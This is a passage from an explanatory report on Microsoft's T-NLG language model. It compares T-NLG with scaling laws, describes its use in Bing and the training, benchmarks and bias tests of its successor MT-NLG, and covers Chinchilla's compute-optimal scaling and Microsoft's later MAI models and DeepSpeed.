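A model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, has no such ceiling at 100 and gives a better measure of progress. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that loss falls as a power of model size. For $N$ parameters and ample training data, the relationship is

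$$L(N)\propto N^{-0.076}$$

Going from 8.3 to 17 billion parameters should therefore multiply the loss by $(8.3/17)^{0.076}\approx0.947$, a fall of 5.3 percent. On WikiText-103, the logarithm of perplexity fell from 2.380 to 2.323, or 2.4 percent. If the law had held exactly, T-NLG would have had a perplexity of about 9.5 instead of 10.21. By the same calculation, NVIDIA's smaller models had already improved less than the law predicted.

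| Increase in parameters | Predicted fall in loss | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million to 2.5 billion | 13.8% | 14.0% |
| 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| 8.3 billion to 17 billion | 5.3% | 2.4% |

This is weaker support for Bisk and colleagues than it first appears, because the larger models had less text for each parameter. All four trained on about 157 billion tokens, which is about 9 per parameter for T-NLG and more than 400 for the smallest model. The models also went through the same text several times. The law applies when data is not the constraint, and Kaplan and colleagues expected smaller gains from size when data is limited. T-NLG's learning rate was also still fairly high when training stopped, which may have hurt its results.

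The comparison is also loose because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law to text similar to their models' training data, whereas WikiText-103 contains only Wikipedia articles. GPT-3 cannot extend the series because OpenAI did not report a score on this benchmark, as the model's training data included Wikipedia.

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI measured GPT-3's loss on held-out text from its own data and found that it continued to follow a power law in computation for two more orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. This is strong evidence against a sudden slowdown at T-NLG's size. But a power law also implies diminishing returns. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, each doubling of the model's size cuts the loss by about 5 percent, so each successive improvement is smaller and costs more. Researchers could therefore agree on the curve and still disagree about whether a larger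 model was worth paying for.

OpenAI also agreed with part of the larger argument. In discussing GPT-3's limitations, Brown and colleagues cited Bisk and colleagues on the lack of experience beyond text, and wrote that scaling pure prediction "is likely to hit limits". They suggested learning goals from people, fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good results) and adding images. Developers have since done all three, on top of much larger text pretraining, and by 2026 the leading models could do expert-level work in many fields. Large-scale text pretraining was therefore productive, but it is unclear from these models how far text alone would have led.

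## What came after it, up to Megatron-Turing NLG 530B?

In September 2020 Microsoft announced that Bing was using T-NLG to suggest search queries, the only product use it clearly documented for the model. That month it also licensed OpenAI's much larger GPT-3. T-NLG's successor, Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (MT-NLG), which Microsoft built with NVIDIA, followed in October 2021. With 530 billion parameters, it was the largest dense language model of its time. Five months later DeepMind reported better results from a model about an eighth of MT-NLG's size that had trained on five times as much text, so parameter count alone was no longer a good measure of progress.

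### T-NLG in Microsoft's products

Microsoft's *Introducing the next wave of AI at Scale innovations in Bing* describes Next Phrase Prediction, which used T-NLG to generate the rest of a phrase while a user typed a query. Bing's autosuggest draws on earlier searches to complete common queries, but long queries are often new, and before this feature Bing could complete only the current word in them.

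Ideally, such a feature runs the model after every keystroke. Microsoft said it had made this feasible by compressing the models, storing intermediate results and using faster hardware. Bing was probably running a model much smaller than the full T-NLG, since Turing search models with at most 600 million parameters had at first taken more than half a second per run. Microsoft did not give the model's size.

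In the same post, Microsoft introduced a generative model for Bing's "People Also Ask" box. The model processed billions of web documents in advance and wrote pairs of questions and answers, which Bing could show when one of those documents appeared in the results. A large model would be more practical here because users don't have to wait for it to run. Microsoft presented the updates as a group that used T-NLG but named the model only for autosuggest, so T-NLG's role in "People Also Ask" is likely but unconfirmed.

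Other Turing-branded features used models that represent text rather than generate it. One, T-NLR, went into parts of Bing's ranking and question answering. The day after T-NLG's announcement, a Bing employee hinted on Twitter that the Turing team's work would soon power web ranking, Search Engine Roundtable reported, and readers could easily have taken this to mean T-NLG. A multilingual relative, T-ULR, helped Bing answer questions in more than 100 languages, and a later version powered features in Word, Outlook and Teams.

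Microsoft previewed a semantic search product for Azure, its cloud service, in March 2021, but built it on models other than T-NLG, such as UniLM and MiniLM. Microsoft's *AI at Scale*, a timeline that runs to September 2021, lists no use of T-NLG in Office or Azure.

### The GPT-3 license

On 22 September 2020 Scott announced that Microsoft would "exclusively" license GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) said the license covered Microsoft's own products and services, and that other customers could keep using GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid online API. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out that the license was therefore not exclusive in the everyday sense.

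According to ETCentric's *Microsoft Inks Deal with OpenAI for Exclusive GPT-3 License* (2020), the uses Scott proposed for GPT-3 included help with writing and summaries of long texts, both of which Microsoft had proposed for T-NLG seven months earlier. GPT-3 was ten times as large and had beaten T-NLG on LAMBADA, so Microsoft had little reason to build new writing tools on T-NLG. It still continued its own line of models. It did not explain why, but they gave it an alternative to OpenAI's models and a way to demonstrate DeepSpeed.

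### MT-NLG and pipeline parallelism

Microsoft and NVIDIA used the same main title for their announcement of MT-NLG and for the paper that followed in 2022. The announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, calls the model the "successor to Turing NLG 17B and Megatron-LM". It had 105 layers, each 20,480 numbers wide, which the standard formula turns into

$$12\times105\times20480^2\approx528\ \text{billion parameters}$$

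before counting the vocabulary. T-NLG had 78 layers. Most of the growth came from width, which was nearly five times T-NLG's and counts twice in the formula.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* puts the memory for weights, gradients and optimizer data at 20 bytes per parameter, or about 10.6 terabytes. This is four bytes per parameter more than in the accounting for T-NLG because it includes a 32-bit copy of the gradients. The researchers trained on Selene, an NVIDIA supercomputer whose servers each had eight 80 GB A100 GPUs, for a total of only 640 GB per server. Tensor slicing across several servers would have been very slow, so they needed another way to divide the model.

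Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth, giving each group of GPUs a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Stages communicate only at their boundaries, sending activations forward to the next stage and gradients back to the previous one. In MT-NLG, the activations for one sequence of 2,048 tokens take up about 84 MB. A three-layer stage passes on this amount once in each direction, whereas tensor slicing requires 18 all-reduces of that size for the same three layers.

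If the whole batch moved through the stages together, only one stage would be working at any moment. DeepSpeed therefore cuts the batch into micro-batches and sends them through in succession, so that the stages can work on different ones at the same time. Some GPUs still sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of a step and empties at the end. With $m$ micro-batches and $p$ stages, the share of time in use is

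$$\frac{m}{m+p-1}$$

Microsoft had added this method to DeepSpeed in September 2020. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed* reports tests with a model of GPT-3's size on 800 V100 GPUs. Pipelining and slicing worked without data parallelism but ran slowly, while pipelining and data parallelism without slicing ran out of memory. The best combinations of all three reached 49 teraflops per GPU.

The researchers divided MT-NLG into 35 stages of three layers each and split each stage across the eight GPUs of a server. One copy of the model therefore took up 280 GPUs, and they used data parallelism to run more copies. With 8, 10 and 12 copies sharing a batch of 1,920 sequences, they measured 126, 121 and 113 teraflops per GPU, respectively.

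Pipelining explains part of this decline. With more copies, each one gets fewer sequences and so has less work to keep its pipeline full. If each micro-batch was a single sequence, the formula implies that each pipeline was busy 88 percent of the time with 8 copies and 82 percent with 12. This difference would account for a little over half of the drop in speed.

ZeRO, which had made T-NLG practical, was less important for MT-NLG. The 10.6 terabytes, spread over 280 GPUs, come to about 38 GB per GPU, which fits without ZeRO. The 2020 version of the three-way system included ZeRO's first stage, but Microsoft and NVIDIA did not specify whether the MT-NLG run used it.

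MT-NLG trained on 270 billion tokens. At the measured speeds, this would have taken 35 to 48 days, plus some extra time because the researchers used smaller batches at the start.

### What carried over from T-NLG

MT-NLG's clearest link to T-NLG was its software. For both models, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM split the model across GPUs and Microsoft's DeepSpeed coordinated the copies. Some of the people were the same too. Samyam Rajbhandari, the lead author of *ZeRO*, worked on MT-NLG, as did Xia Song, who was a manager in the group behind T-NLG according to Microsoft's *Project Turing*. Corby Rosset, who signed the T-NLG announcement, is not listed as a contributor to MT-NLG.

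The researchers trained MT-NLG from random initial weights rather than reusing T-NLG's. They had to limit the spread of these weights because the model didn't learn when it was too wide. They also found that high learning rates made training unstable and settled on $5\times10^{-5}$, a third of T-NLG's peak rate.

NVIDIA's role had grown from supplying code to building the model jointly. The two companies also published far more than Microsoft had for T-NLG, including a table of all 15 data sources and how often each was used in training. Eleven came from the Pile, an open collection that includes books, scientific papers and code. Two more were snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers discarded about 80 percent of the text in these snapshots as low quality. The last two sources, RealNews and CC-Stories, had also been used to train Megatron 8.3B.

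### Results, bias and independent tests

The researchers tested MT-NLG mainly by prompting it, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, whereas Microsoft had fine-tuned T-NLG to write summaries and answer questions. The table compares MT-NLG's accuracy when the prompt included worked examples with the accuracy of strong models that other researchers had fine-tuned for each test.

| Test | Task | GPT-3 | MT-NLG | Fine-tuned model |
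|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 87.2% | None listed |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a paragraph | 77.5% | 84.8% | 91.4% |
| RACE-h | Answer exam questions on an article | 46.8% | 47.9% | 91.4% |
| Winogrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 77.7% | 78.9% | 91.3% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest next action | 79.3% | 82.4% | 93.9% |
| PiQA | Choose how to do an everyday task | 82.3% | 83.2% | 90.1% |
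| ANLI, round 2 | Judge whether a statement follows | 34.0% | 39.6% | 51.4% |
| WiC | Compare a word's meaning in two sentences | 55.3% | 58.5% | 77.9% |

MT-NLG beat GPT-3 on all eight, but several of the gains are small for a model three times the size. Its lead on LAMBADA is about 39 of 5,153 passages, which could be chance. It also remained well behind the fine-tuned models. The prompt format may have lowered its score on RACE-h, since Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, had scored 71.6 percent with a different format.

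Microsoft and NVIDIA noted that MT-NLG had trained on fewer tokens than earlier models, and took its results as a sign that larger models learn faster. That is a fair reading of the comparison with GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens, but the comparison doesn't show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done even better.

The paper also examines bias. For 78 percent of 323 occupations, the model gave words such as "man" a higher probability than words such as "woman". Nearly 80 percent of the 100 adjectives it used most often were the same for men and women, but those distinctive of women included "beautiful" and "attractive". The results for ethnicity were worse. The model associated offensive stereotypes with each group and used more negative words about Black people. The researchers called these results "clearly unacceptable for deployment" and said nobody should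 put the model into production without countermeasures, which they had deliberately left out of training.

MT-NLG was not public, although academics could apply to use it through Microsoft's Turing program. Microsoft also gave Stanford University access for an independent test of 30 language models, according to *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022). The Stanford researchers listed it as "TNLG v2", treating it as a second version of T-NLG.

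*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports the full results. MT-NLG was the second most accurate model, behind OpenAI's text-davinci-002. It was less dependable when the researchers made small changes to the text, such as adding typos, which cut its accuracy on one test of questions about stories from 72.6 to 38.9 percent. On another test, MT-NLG was among the three most accurate models, and only these three gave answers to ambiguous questions that leaned towards common social stereotypes.

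An Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters came close to MT-NLG on most tests. MT-NLG had a clear advantage only in recalling facts, scoring 38.5 percent against 28.7 on one set of questions and 34.3 against 22.3 on another. The Anthropic model had extra training to follow instructions, so the models differed in more than size, but the results showed that a developer could make up for a tenfold difference in parameters by other means. Liang and colleagues also found that larger models were reliably more accurate within a single family trained with similar methods.

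### Why parameter count stopped being a good measure

In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that when a model's size doubles, its training tokens should double too. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter.

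DeepMind tested the rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of computation as Gopher but on four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and MT-NLG on a wide range of tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-NLG | 17 billion | 157 billion | 9 | $1.6\times10^{22}$ |
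| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | $3.2\times10^{23}$ |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | $8.6\times10^{23}$ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | $5.9\times10^{23}$ |

The last column estimates training computation at six operations per parameter per token. By this estimate, training Chinchilla took about two thirds as much computation as training MT-NLG. Chinchilla also takes less computation to run, because it has far fewer parameters.

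With 20 tokens per parameter, the best model size $P$ for a given amount of computation $C$ follows from

$$C = 6P\times20P = 120P^2$$

The computation used to train MT-NLG would have suited a model of about 85 billion parameters, so MT-NLG was roughly six times the ideal size. The smaller model would have needed 1.7 trillion training tokens, five times as many as MT-NLG's developers had collected. T-NLG was much closer to its ideal size, with one and a half times the roughly 12 billion parameters that suited its computation. That ratio somewhat understates how oversized T-NLG was, because many of its training tokens were probably repeats.

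The rule contradicted earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which had favored larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes the difference to the Kaplan group's reliance on early results from unfinished training runs, which made large, briefly trained models look better than they were. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI found that one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods of estimating the best ratio fitted the data poorly. Their corrected version agreed with the other two, which supports the figure of about 20.

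That figure gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, but it does not account for the cost of using the model afterwards, so it is not a general recommendation. A company that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more text than the figure implies.

### Microsoft's models and DeepSpeed in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI's models in the following years, including for its Copilot assistant, but began releasing a new series of its own under the name MAI. The speech model MAI-Voice appeared in August 2025, according to The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*. In June 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the company's AI business, announced seven models in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. The main one was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft said it had trained without output from other companies'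 models, The Stack reported.

By then the partnership with OpenAI had loosened. New terms in April 2026 made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft still owns part of OpenAI and offers OpenAI's models on Azure.

In October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a pretrained model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 165 times as many as T-NLG. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that training took 38 days on 16,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. The model is sparse and uses 80 billion parameters on each token. That is less than five times as many as T-NLG used, and far fewer than MT-NLG's 530 billion.

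Suleyman told employees that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computation to train, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), which relayed a Business Insider report. He claimed less in public in November. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that Microsoft's base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, which Suleyman described as "in the same ballpark". OpenAI's figures were about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models.

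Microsoft's marketing had also moved away from size. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertised the company's November releases by how closely they matched rival models and how much less they cost. It said, for example, that MAI Code 2 had 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price.

DeepSpeed also became useful to people without a large cluster. ZeRO-Offload, released in September 2020, moves some of the data structures used in training to a computer's main memory, which let a single V100 GPU train a model with 13 billion parameters. ZeRO-Infinity, released in April 2021, could also use fast storage drives. Microsoft said ZeRO-Infinity could fine-tune a model with a trillion parameters on one DGX-2 server, whereas T-NLG had needed 16 for its pretraining.

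In May 2025 the PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, accepted DeepSpeed, which Microsoft had hosted alone, as one of its projects. PyTorch has its own tool, Fully Sharded Data Parallel, which divides weights, gradients and optimizer data among GPUs. Its developers cite ZeRO's third stage as an inspiration.
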